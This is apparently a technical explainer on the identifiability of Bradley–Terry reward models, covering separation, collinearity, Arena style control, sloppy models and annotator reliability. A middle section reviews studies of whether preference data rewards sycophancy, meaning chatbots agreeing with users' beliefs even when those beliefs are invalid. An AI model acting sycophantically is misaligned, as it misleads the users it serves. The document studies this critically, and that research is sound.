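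Penalties can even change the order of the options. One older remedy adds a small number ε of wins in both directions to every pair. In Yan's example, this ranks the options A, B, C, D when ε is 0.1 but A, C, B, D when ε is 0.5, although no chain of wins leads from C to B. Yan instead adds the wins only to pairs that people compared, and the order is then the same for every ε he tries from 0.001 to 2. The gap between A and C still shrinks as ε grows, from 6.9 when ε is 0.001 to 2.4 when it is 0.1 and 0.7 when it is 1.

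Dropping the feature responsible for the infinite estimate is a worse remedy. Rusch and colleagues advise against it because it removes a highly predictive feature and biases the remaining weights. The statistics program Stata drops both the feature and the affected observations by default, so the published weights could omit the strongest preference in a survey.

Penalties are also common where separation is not the main concern. Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, includes one in its extended Bradley–Terry score to prevent overfitting and make the solution unique. A penalized score can be finite even when the unpenalized score would be infinite, so separation has to be tested for first.

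A report on the ten votes could state that A won every comparison, that the 95% interval for the reward difference starts at 1.55 and has no upper end, and that the estimate with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 is 3.4. It should also give the estimate with λ = 0.01, which is 5.2. Readers can then see that A's lead is well supported but its size is poorly determined. For example, the claim that A's lead is twice as large as another lead of 1.7 would hold under the first penalty but not the second.

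### Why single answers are almost always separated

Chatbot rankings rarely have infinite estimates, because each chatbot is compared many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a ranking of 130 chatbots with more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot on average. In reward model training data, by contrast, annotators typically compare each answer only once. N answers then give only N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer from randomly chosen pairs takes on the order of N log N. Ford's condition alone requires at least N, since every answer must have both a win and a loss.

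If each answer had its own score, each pair's scores would be estimated from a single vote. The winner's estimated score would rise without limit relative to the loser's, and the score gap between answers from different pairs could take any value.

Shared features make finite estimates possible. If the reward depends only on length, and annotators choose the longer answer in 40 of 60 different pairs, the weight on length is finite because they choose the shorter answer in the other 20. These conflicting choices come from different pairs, so using them to estimate the reward difference within any one pair assumes that length affects all pairs in the same way. That estimate is then largely a prediction from choices about other answers.

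Neural networks also share parameters across answers, but a large network may be flexible enough to fit every training choice. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that single yes-or-no labels could in principle push reward differences towards infinity. They say the network's smoothness, which gives similar answers similar rewards, helps keep the differences finite. Stopping training early has a similar effect to stopping the optimizer at 8 in the ten-vote example. In their experiments with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, two passes through the training data gave better predictions of held-out choices from the same dataset, but three did better on a separate benchmark, so accuracy alone did not settle when to stop.

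The MultiPref dataset has four annotations for each comparison, which provide some direct evidence of a preference's size. A four-to-none result suggests a larger reward difference than three to one, but a single label cannot distinguish the two. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to assign larger reward differences to comparisons with more agreement, and its accuracy on the benchmark was 3.0 percentage points higher than the standard model's.

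## Features that vary together

A weight can have a finite best fit and still be hard to determine because its feature rarely varies independently of other features. If long answers nearly always contain lists, people's choices between long and short answers show how much they like length and lists together, but provide little information about how much they like each one. This pattern, called collinearity, leaves the individual weights uncertain even though some combination of them is estimated precisely.

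### Two features with a correlation of 0.95

Suppose people compare 2,000 pairs of answers, each with one long answer and one short one, and exactly one answer in each pair contains a list. The long answer has the list in 1,950 pairs and the short answer has it in the other 50. If each feature difference counts as 1 or −1 and the answers appear in random order, both differences have a variance of 1 and their correlation is (1,950 − 50)/2,000, or 0.95. People choose the long answer 60% of the time in both groups (1,170 of 1,950 pairs and 30 of 50).

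The large group determines the sum of the two weights and the small group determines their difference:

length weight + list weight = log(1,170/780) = 0.41

length weight − list weight = log(30/20) = 0.41

The best fit is therefore 0.41 for length and 0 for lists. The apparent finding that people care about length and not at all about lists depends on 50 votes. If five of the people who chose a long plain answer had chosen the short one with a list, both weights would have been 0.20.

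Every comparison has p(1 − p) = 0.24, so each diagonal entry of the Hessian is 480 and the off-diagonal entry is 456. Once the other weight adjusts, the curvature for either weight falls to 480 − 456²/480 = 46.8, which gives a standard error of 0.146. With uncorrelated features it would have been 0.046. In general, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of each weight by

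1 / (1 − ρ²)

The variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), is 10.3 when the correlation ρ between two features is 0.95, so the standard error of each weight is 3.2 times as large as it would be if the features were uncorrelated. The standard error is 15% larger at a correlation of 0.5, 67% larger at 0.8, and about seven times as large at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, the weights are structurally non-identifiable.

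On a graph with one weight on each axis, the lines of equal deviance are long, narrow ellipses. The eigenvalue is 936 in the direction that raises both weights equally, and 24 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. The ellipses are therefore √(936/24), or about 6.2, times as long as they are wide. The eigenvector with the small eigenvalue, (0.71, −0.71), identifies the loose combination as length minus lists. Refitting while the length weight is held fixed follows the same valley:

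| Length weight (held) | List weight (refitted) | Sum | Deviance | Deviance if the list weight stayed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 7.9 | 80.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 20.5 |
| 0.41 (best fit) | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.19 | 0.41 | 1.7 | 17.9 |

The profile of each weight is a wide bowl and the profile of the sum is a narrow one:

| Quantity | Best fit | 95% likelihood-based interval |
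|---|---|---|
| Length weight | 0.41 | 0.12 to 0.70 |
| List weight | 0 | −0.29 to 0.28 |
| Length plus lists | 0.41 | 0.32 to 0.50 |
| Length minus lists | 0.41 | −0.15 to 0.99 |

Testing weights one at a time can lead to serious mistakes here. With the five switched votes, both intervals would include zero, so an analyst might drop both features as unimportant, even though setting both weights to zero would give a deviance of about 78.

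The uncertainty in the weights hardly affects predictions for typical pairs. The model predicts that 58% to 62% of people will choose a long answer with a list over a short plain one, but the range widens to 46% to 73% for a long plain answer against a short one with a list. Preston and colleagues warn that parameters that do not matter in the setting that produced the data can become critical when someone uses the model elsewhere. That would happen here if a developer used the weights to train a chatbot to write long answers without lists.

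Reducing the standard errors to 0.046 would take about ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, but far fewer if the comparisons were chosen to break the correlation. With more than two features, ρ² becomes the share of one feature's variation that all the others together can predict, so a table of pairwise correlations isn't enough to detect the problem. For example, if a sixth feature is the sum of five independent features with equal variances, its correlation with each is only 0.45, yet none of the six weights is identifiable.

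### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the Arena ranking under the name Chatbot Arena, describes an attempt to separate the style of answers from their substance. It adds four style features to the usual Bradley–Terry regression:

log-odds of A winning = (score of chatbot A − score of chatbot B) + Σ style weight × style difference

Each style difference is calculated as (A − B)/(A + B) and then normalized so that the weights can be compared. Before normalization, lengths of 520 and 500 tokens (word fragments) give a difference of 0.02, while lengths of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33.

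In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and the tone of the answers. The table shows the published weights from both versions.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 2024, formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 2024, length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
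| 2025, with emoji and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

In the 2025 version, one normalized unit of extra length raises an even chance of winning to about 56%, and one unit of extra headers raises it to 50.7%. Neither post gives intervals for the style weights.

The changes between rows still provide some information about collinearity. Leaving out length more than triples the weight on lists, because that weight then includes the effect of the extra length that comes with lists. In a linear approximation, the increase equals the length weight times the extra length that accompanies one more unit of lists. That extra length is therefore (0.111 − 0.031)/0.249, or 0.32 units. The same calculation gives 0.08 for headers and 0.15 for bold text. If the normalized features have equal variances and the three formatting features are positively correlated, the formatting features account for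 13% to 30% of the variation in length that remains after controlling for the chatbots' identities. This would raise the standard error of the length weight by only 7% to 20%.

Collinearity this mild has little effect with so many votes. With a million votes, the weight on an uncorrelated feature with a variance of 1 would have a standard error of roughly 0.002. Sampling error therefore probably doesn't explain why length has a larger weight than any formatting feature. The order of the small weights is less certain, since lists rank above headers in 2024 and below them in 2025. Readers can't tell whether chance explains the reversal, because the weights are reported without intervals and the later regression includes extra features.

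A language model assigns each answer exactly one of five tones, so the five tone differences between two answers always add up to zero. As with the scores of options, adding the same constant to all five weights therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. If the software rescales each tone separately, the constant differs between tones, but the flat direction remains. Chen and colleagues report weights of −0.043 for negative, −0.026 for neutral and 0.029 for very positive, and conclude that voters penalize neutral and negative tones. The votes can support the claim that neutral answers do worse than very positive ones, but they don't determine the zero point, which comes from a convention or a penalty in the software.

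Style can also be collinear with the chatbots. If one chatbot always wrote long answers and another always wrote short ones, votes between those two could not separate length from quality. Claude 3 Opus moved from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length, to 8th when it controlled for formatting, and to 10th when it controlled for both. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, faced an extreme form of this problem in a benchmark that uses an AI judge. A developer could shorten a chatbot's answers to the questions it handles badly, so that the adjustment would attribute the poor answers to length. They added a weak penalty on the length weight, which makes the regression attribute such failures to the chatbot first. This is sensible for a benchmark, but the split between length and the chatbot then depends on the penalty rather than on the judge's preferences.

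### A tight interval around the wrong quantity

LMSYS cautions that its analysis is observational and that unmeasured factors may affect both length and quality. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. Collecting more votes does not reduce this confounding.

Suppose people are indifferent to length itself but choose an answer that explains its reasoning over one that doesn't 65% of the time. In 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, only the longer answer explains its reasoning. In the other 3,000, either both answers do or neither does. The longer answer wins 60.5% of the time overall.

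| Features in the regression | Length weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Length and explained reasoning | 0 | −0.07 to 0.07 |

The interval in the top row is narrow and excludes the true effect, which is zero. Neither the Hessian nor the profile would reveal the problem, because the model doesn't include explanations. Adding explanations as a feature corrects the estimate but widens the interval, because they are correlated with length. An analyst who removes correlated features to narrow the intervals may therefore be replacing collinearity with confounding.

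Sometimes a weight is odd enough to raise suspicion. In a similar ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought, or that confounders may be responsible. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. If slower answers are better in ways the regression doesn't measure, this control penalizes models for giving better answers.

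Changing a feature directly gives better evidence. Dubois and colleagues told the same chatbots to answer either concisely or in detail. The win rate of one GPT-4 version ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without length control, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The regression evidently captured much of the effect of length on the AI judge, but it may not have isolated that effect completely, because a request for detail also changes the content.

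In May 2026, Arena added a correction to its ranking for a bias towards the answer on the left, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If Arena assigns the positions at random, position is not confounded with other features of the answers, so its weight can be interpreted causally, unlike the weight on length.

### The sycophancy regression

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a similar regression to test whether human preferences encourage chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs (their appendix lists 24, but they combine two in the results). Each feature difference was 1, 0 or −1.

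Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning the comparison by more than about 6 percentage points. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

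That accuracy supports the features as a set but not their individual weights. In the example with lists, a model that puts all the weight on lists predicts 59.5% of the 2,000 choices correctly, and one that puts it all on length predicts 60%. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference that small would not be detectable.

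Sharma and colleagues use a Bayesian regression in which the prior for each weight is a Laplace distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a scale of 0.01. This prior gives 95% probability to weights between −0.03 and 0.03, or effects of less than 0.75 percentage points. Effects near 6 points are far outside that range, so they must come from the choices, but the prior still shrinks them. At the most probable weights, it offsets 100 wins for each nonzero weight. For example, suppose a feature is unrelated to the others and differs in 7,500 comparisons, and the answer with more of it wins 4,050 of them. The maximum likelihood weight is 0.16, but the prior reduces it to 0.11. Sharma and colleagues chose the scale to maximize held-out accuracy, which is reasonable for prediction but doesn't make the sizes of the weights unbiased.

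A Laplace prior can also hide collinearity. If two features were identical, the prior would give equal density to every split of a positive total between two positive weights. The interval for each weight would run from about zero to the total, and it would be finite only because of the prior.

Sharma and colleagues checked for this by computing the correlations between weights in the posterior, the distribution that combines prior and data. The strongest correlation was −0.3, between matching beliefs the user states and matching beliefs the user implies. This is mild. If the posterior is roughly normal, knowing one of the two weights exactly would narrow the interval for the other by only 5%. They reported the combined effect of the two features as a precaution. A combined effect is a good quantity to interpret, but comparing it with single weights can overstate its relative importance,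 since two other related features, such as "engaging" and "entertaining", might also rise in the ranking if combined.

They also refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and found consistent trends. This consistency is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two of these datasets share four fifths of their comparisons, so even a weakly determined weight would typically move by less than half its standard error. Still, the consistent trends and the low posterior correlations together suggest that collinearity is not the main threat to their result.

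They tested for confounding by hiding one measured feature at a time. The effects changed somewhat, but the overall pattern held. This shows what would happen if a missing feature resembled one of the measured ones, but a confounder unlike any of them could change the effects more.

Another limitation is that the model adds the features together, so the weight on matching the user's beliefs is the same whether the user is right or wrong. Including truthfulness as a feature controls for differences in truthfulness between the two answers, but it doesn't change this. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded both the validity of users' claims and how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did,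 minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement was much weaker for these invalid claims than for the valid ones, so part of the weight they estimated for matching the user's beliefs probably reflects appropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters favored agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. These margins do not adjust for other differences between the answers, such as politeness or detail.

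Whether such preferences make chatbots sycophantic is a separate question. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the result counts against treating a positive weight in preference data as the main explanation for a chatbot's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues had already noted that earlier training stages probably contribute.

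The regression still supports the narrower claim that, in these HH-RLHF comparisons, answers that matched the user's beliefs won somewhat more often than answers that were otherwise similar on the measured features.

### Sloppy models

Two correlated features produce one stiff direction and one loose one. Sloppy models have many directions in between, with eigenvalues spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and no clear gap between well-determined and poorly determined combinations. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues found this pattern in all 17 biological models they examined in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest.

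Gutenkunst and colleagues argued that fitting systems biology models to data will often leave many parameters poorly determined. In their test, most models had many parameters with uncertainties above 100%, even with 100 times as many data points as parameters and only 10% uncertainty in each data point. But an earlier 48-parameter model of cell signalling gave predictions tight enough to be useful, although the 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. They therefore advised modellers to focus on predictions unless they are directly interested in the parameters. People who interpret reward weights as statements of values do have a direct interest in the parameters.

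*Sloppy models can be identifiable* disputes that sloppiness implies poor estimates. Its main argument is that an experiment that halves every axis of the confidence region makes all the estimates twice as precise but leaves the ratio of the eigenvalues unchanged. In one example, a 16-parameter model was still sloppy after additional, carefully designed experiments, but the intervals averaged 4.7% of the parameter values and none exceeded 10.5%.

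Reducing sloppiness can be the wrong goal. For a model of six genes, the same paper compared experiments chosen to minimize sloppiness with experiments chosen to maximize the smallest eigenvalue. Maximizing the smallest eigenvalue left the model more sloppy but gave narrower intervals, averaging 16.9% instead of 22.8%. Critics of this line of work reply that experimental design often fails to remove sloppiness and can require too much data. That is a fair point about the amount of data needed, but it implies that the parameters are identifiable in principle.

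A later review, *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), concludes that sloppiness is related to practical identifiability but is not equivalent to any kind of non-identifiability. *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2016) notes that even a zero Hessian eigenvalue, which makes the eigenvalue ratio infinite, does not imply structural non-identifiability, because the fit may still worsen through higher-order terms.

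Ordinary regression is usually not sloppy. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) contrasts sloppy models with fitting a plane to data, where the eigenvalues are roughly equal. In the example with length and lists, the largest eigenvalue is only 39 times the smallest. Two features with equal variances would need a correlation of 0.998 to reach the thousandfold ratio often used to identify a sloppy model. Even at that correlation, two million votes split 60 to 40 would give each weight a standard error of about 0.023, less than a sixth of the standard error in the original example with 2,000 votes.

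## Reward size against annotator reliability

Collinear weights trade off along a straight line because their effects on the reward difference add. An annotator's reliability and the size of a reward trade off along a curve because they multiply. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each annotator a reliability β:

log-odds of choosing A over B = β × [r(A) − r(B)]

An annotator whose reliability β is 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative β tends to choose the worse option. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the choice probabilities the same.

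This affects even the kidney survey, where the standard error of the overall size of the three penalties was only about 2% of its value. The votes determine the product of reliability and penalty, so people who care a great deal but answer carelessly would vote in the same way as people who care less but answer carefully. The ratio of the age penalty to the cancer penalty is unaffected, because a common reliability cancels out of it. But if a second group's weights were all half as large, its members might care half as much or answer half as reliably, so the weights alone can't be used to compare how much the two groups care.

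### One comparison, two unknowns

Write Δ for the reward difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* derives the Fisher information that one choice provides about Δ and β together:

| | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | p(1 − p)β² | p(1 − p)βΔ |
| β | p(1 − p)βΔ | p(1 − p)Δ² |

The determinant is zero, so the matrix has rank one at most. Repeating the comparison multiplies every entry by the number of votes but leaves the rank unchanged. The curvature is zero along the null vector (Δ, −β), which raises the reward difference and lowers the reliability by the same percentage.

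The straight line along the Hessian's null vector matches the curve of constant likelihood only near the fitted point. Suppose 70 of 100 choices favour A, and the software reports β = 1 and Δ = 0.85. The table compares the line with the curve, βΔ = 0.85.

| Increase in Δ | β on the straight line | Deviance there | β on the curve | Deviance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.91 | 0 |
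| 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 16.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The line ends at a reliability of zero, where the model gives each option a probability of one half and fits badly. Extrapolating along it would wrongly suggest that the votes put a limit on Δ. The profile avoids this mistake because it follows the curve, where the deviance is zero throughout. If β and Δ are both positive, taking logarithms also avoids it, because the curve becomes a straight line on which log β + log Δ is constant.

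Low reliability increases the number of votes needed, even when the analyst knows β. Each vote then provides β²p(1 − p) of information about Δ, so near an even split, halving β quadruples the votes needed for the same precision. The paper also proves that identifying the better option with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 3.24/(βΔ)² votes, which is 324 when βΔ is 0.1. A near-even vote may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that most annotators missed a large difference between them.

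### Default tendencies

People may also lean towards an option for reasons unrelated to its reward, such as its position on the screen. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* adds a default tendency η and lets both η and β, which it calls attention, differ between pairs:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × [r(A) − r(B)]

If the default η can take any value for each pair of options, any set of rewards can explain any choices, because η can make up the difference between the log-odds the rewards predict and those observed. Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time, so the log-odds of choosing A are 0.85. With β = 1, A's reward could be higher by 1 with η = −0.15, or B's reward could be higher by 1 with η = 1.85.

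Setting all the defaults to zero restores the order of the options but not the sizes of the gaps. In the three-patient example, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 for a, b and c reproduce the observed 63%, 72% and 58% exactly if attention is 0.059, 0.094 and 0.323 for the three pairs. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 do so too, with other values for attention. The standard model avoids this freedom by assuming equal attention for every pair. (Uneven attention can also produce cyclic choices, which no set of scores fits.)

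This matters because reliability can vary a lot between annotators. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. The slope relating log-odds to that difference ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 between people, a factor of six.

Response times helped separate hard choices from close ones. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, whereas its response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little per choice, and judging angles is simpler than judging chatbot answers.

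### Anchors

The experiment with tilted bars could measure reliability because the researchers knew the size of a difference in advance. Money can provide a known difference for preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which studies how to allocate resources using people's stated preferences, proposes attaching payments to the options. If the payment for A exceeds the payment for B by m, the log-odds become β(Δ + m), with Δ measured in money.

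Suppose 70% choose A when neither option comes with a payment, and the split becomes even when B comes with an extra $2. Then Δ is $2, and β is 0.85/2, or about 0.42 per dollar. The paper uses a simpler version that offers the same option twice with different payments, so the choices depend only on β and m. But if everyone takes the larger payment, the data are separated and the estimate of β is infinite. The method also assumes that people are as reliable when they compare two essays as when they compare two sums of money, but they may be more reliable with money.

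Rating thresholds are another kind of anchor. In the model of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, each answer has an average reward r and a standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ( [r(A) − r(B)] / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes nothing, so a large average lead with a large spread looks the same as a small lead with a small spread. The remedy is to ask how often each answer exceeds two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of those two probabilities, then

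s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, if the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1, the gap between them is the unit of reward. An answer that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 31% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5, so s and r are both 0.67.

The proof assumes that the threshold judgments and the preferences come from the same underlying evaluations, but in the paper's experiments the threshold labels came from other reward models or from AI judges. The resulting scale partly reflects their evaluations, so it is risky to interpret it as the strength of people's preferences.

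### What several annotators fix

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, write the unknowns as a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each option, where each entry is the annotator's reliability times the option's reward. Because the rows are multiples of one another, the table determines the ratio of any two annotators' reliabilities even without anchors, but not how to split each entry into reliability and reward.

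Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, state conditions under which choices are enough to fix these ratios. Comparisons must connect all the options, and shared pairs with unequal rewards must connect all the annotators whose reliability isn't zero. Two sets of parameters that give the same choice probabilities are then related by

new reward = a × old reward + b

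new reliability = old reliability / a

for some constants a ≠ 0 and b. Ratios of reward differences are safe to interpret under these conditions, as are ratios of reliabilities.

Reward size and annotator reliability can remain confounded even when the comparisons connect all the options. If one annotator compares only A with B and another only B with C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit no better than 10, 1 and 0, because a lower reliability for the first annotator can offset the larger gap between A and B. Having both annotators judge the same pair is sufficient to link their reliabilities, but not necessary. If the first annotator judges both A against B and B against C, the model implies that annotator's log-odds for A against C, which can be compared with those of someone who judges only that pair.

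The constant a can be negative, which reverses every reward and every reliability. Hosseini and colleagues rescale the reliabilities so that the largest has size 1, but this does not fix the sign. To choose the sign, they start the optimizer with all rewards equal and all annotators trusted, so that the majority determines the initial direction. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who tended to answer in reverse, the optimizer found the right orientation in all 200 runs from this start, but in only 36% of runs from a large random starting point. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it never found the right orientation from the equal start. Both orientations fit equally well, so a profile or Hessian computed around either one cannot show which is right.

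Questions with known answers, which crowdsourcing platforms often use to screen workers, can determine the sign. They set the unit of reward only if the size of the reward difference is also known. An annotator with negative reliability may be neither careless nor malicious, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers could override a legitimate minority view.

### A reliability ratio with no upper limit

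Identifiable ratios can still be practically non-identifiable. Suppose Kim and Lee each judge the same pair 100 times. Kim chooses A 55 times and Lee chooses it 70 times. Treating the judgments as independent, their estimated log-odds are

Kim: log(55/45) = 0.20, with standard error 0.20

Lee: log(70/30) = 0.85, with standard error 0.22

The reward difference is the same for both, so Lee's reliability divided by Kim's is 0.847/0.201, or about 4.2.

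To get the curvature-based interval, write u for Kim's log-odds and ρ for the ratio, so that Lee's log-odds are ρu. Kim's votes have a curvature of 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75 and Lee's have 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21. The Hessian's entries are 21u² for ρ, 24.75 + 21ρ² for u and 21ρu for the pair. Once u adjusts, the curvature for ρ is

21u² − (21ρu)² / (24.75 + 21ρ²) = 0.052

This gives a standard error of 4.4 and an interval from −4.3 to 12.8. The interval includes 1, so Kim and Lee might seem equally reliable. It also appears to rule out a ratio of 20.

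For the profile, hold ρ fixed and refit u by solving

55 + 70ρ = 100 × P(Kim chooses A) + 100ρ × P(Lee chooses A)

| Ratio (held) | Kim's predicted share for A | Lee's predicted share for A | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 59.2% | 67.9% | 0.95 |
| 4.2 (best fit) | 55% | 70% | 0 |
| 10 | 52.2% | 70.3% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 70.0% | 0.92 |
| ∞ | 50% | 70% | 1.00 |

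Both conclusions from the curvature were wrong. The votes exclude a ratio of 1 at the 95% level, but they are compatible with 20, 100 or a million. As with the ratio of two patients' leads, the deviance levels off at that of the hypothesis that the denominator is zero, which here means that Kim guesses:

2 × [55 log(0.55/0.5) + 45 log(0.45/0.5)] = 1.00

This is far below 3.84. If both reliabilities are positive, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to infinity, and even a 70% interval has no upper bound.

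The plateau depends only on Kim's votes, so more votes from Lee would not close the interval. If Kim kept choosing A 55% of the time, the plateau would pass 3.84 after about 384 votes. With 400 votes from each annotator, the interval would run from about 2 to about 200. Having both annotators judge several of the same pairs would also help, because the evidence that Kim isn't guessing adds up across pairs.

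Another option is to invert the ratio. Kim's reliability is 0.24 times Lee's, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to about 0.9. This interval is finite because the votes are clear evidence that Lee, whose reliability is now the denominator, is not guessing. A reference annotator should be one whose choices are clearly not random.

### Fieller's problem

Statisticians know the difficulty as Fieller's problem, after E. C. Fieller, who worked out confidence sets for the ratio of two normal means. Holding the ratio at ρ is the same as requiring Lee's log-odds minus ρ times Kim's to be zero. That difference is approximately normal, so the values of ρ that survive are those for which

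(0.847 − 0.201ρ)² / (0.0476 + 0.0404ρ²) ≤ 3.84

where 0.0476 and 0.0404 are the squared standard errors. For very large ρ, the left side approaches 0.201²/0.0404, which is again 1.00. The solutions are all ratios above 1.14 and all ratios below −4.1. The negative ones correspond to Kim leaning slightly towards B, which 55 votes out of 100 do not exclude.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain such sets with a picture. Plot the two estimates as a point, with Kim's on the horizontal axis, and draw an ellipse around it that extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A ratio is the slope of a line through the origin, and the confidence set contains the slope of every such line that touches the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, the slopes include arbitrarily large values. If it contains the origin, every line touches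 it.

| Votes for A by Kim and Lee, out of 100 each | Estimated ratio | 95% set for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 65 and 80 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| 55 and 70 | 4.2 | below −4.1 or above 1.1 |
| 55 and 52 | 0.4 | every number |

A confidence set that includes every number is the right answer when both annotators might be guessing. If the reward difference is zero, each annotator chooses A half the time, regardless of reliability.

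Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* that, for a class of problems of this kind, no interval can have both positive guaranteed coverage and finite expected length. Dufour (1997) extended the result in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* to a broader class that can include discrete data.

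For Kim and Lee, any method that always returns a finite interval has a guaranteed coverage of zero. There are only 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs of vote totals, so if each pair gives a finite interval, one of these intervals has the highest upper end, M. Kim's reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the true ratio can exceed M, in which case none of the intervals contains it.

The curvature-based interval can miss the true ratio in most surveys. If Kim's true probability of choosing A is 50.25% and Lee's is 70%, the true ratio is about 85. The curvature-based interval would contain 85 in only about one survey in six, while the likelihood-based set would contain it in about 95%.

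Dufour shows that corrected standard errors and bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data) do not help as long as the resulting intervals are always finite. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, point out that a larger sample of fixed size does not help either in regressions whose explanatory variables contain measurement error. More votes narrow the range of true values for which the method performs badly, but never eliminate it.

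Tsao (1998) found that reporting the likelihood-based interval only when it is finite is not justifiable, because under some conditions the minimum coverage of the finite intervals is zero. If Kim is nearly guessing, the interval is finite only when at least 60 of Kim's 100 votes happen to fall on one side, which makes Kim look much more reliable than Kim is.

### Setting reliability to 1

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets every reliability to 1, so many analysts would object that the problem is artificial. The main analysis in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* also fixes reliability at 1, which gives the reward difference a finite interval. This is reasonable if the purpose is to predict how the same annotators would vote on similar pairs.

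With a single annotator, or several who are equally reliable, setting the reliability parameter β to 1 only fixes the unit of reward. The difference in reward between two options is then the log-odds of this group choosing one over the other, and the choice of unit can't be tested against the data. Setting β to 1 becomes a substantive assumption when someone interprets the size of that difference as how much people care, or compares it with a difference from another group.

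Setting β to 1 for every annotator is a stronger step when their reliability may differ, because it restricts which choices the model can predict. Dufour criticizes the habit of imposing restrictions to remove identification problems, since they can "rule out plausible data distributions". Hosseini and colleagues show how much this restriction can hurt performance. They trained a simulated robot arm on preferences from four simulated annotators, one of whom tended to answer in reverse. The method that weighted all four equally almost never succeeded at the task, while the one that learned their reliabilities succeeded about 85% of the time.

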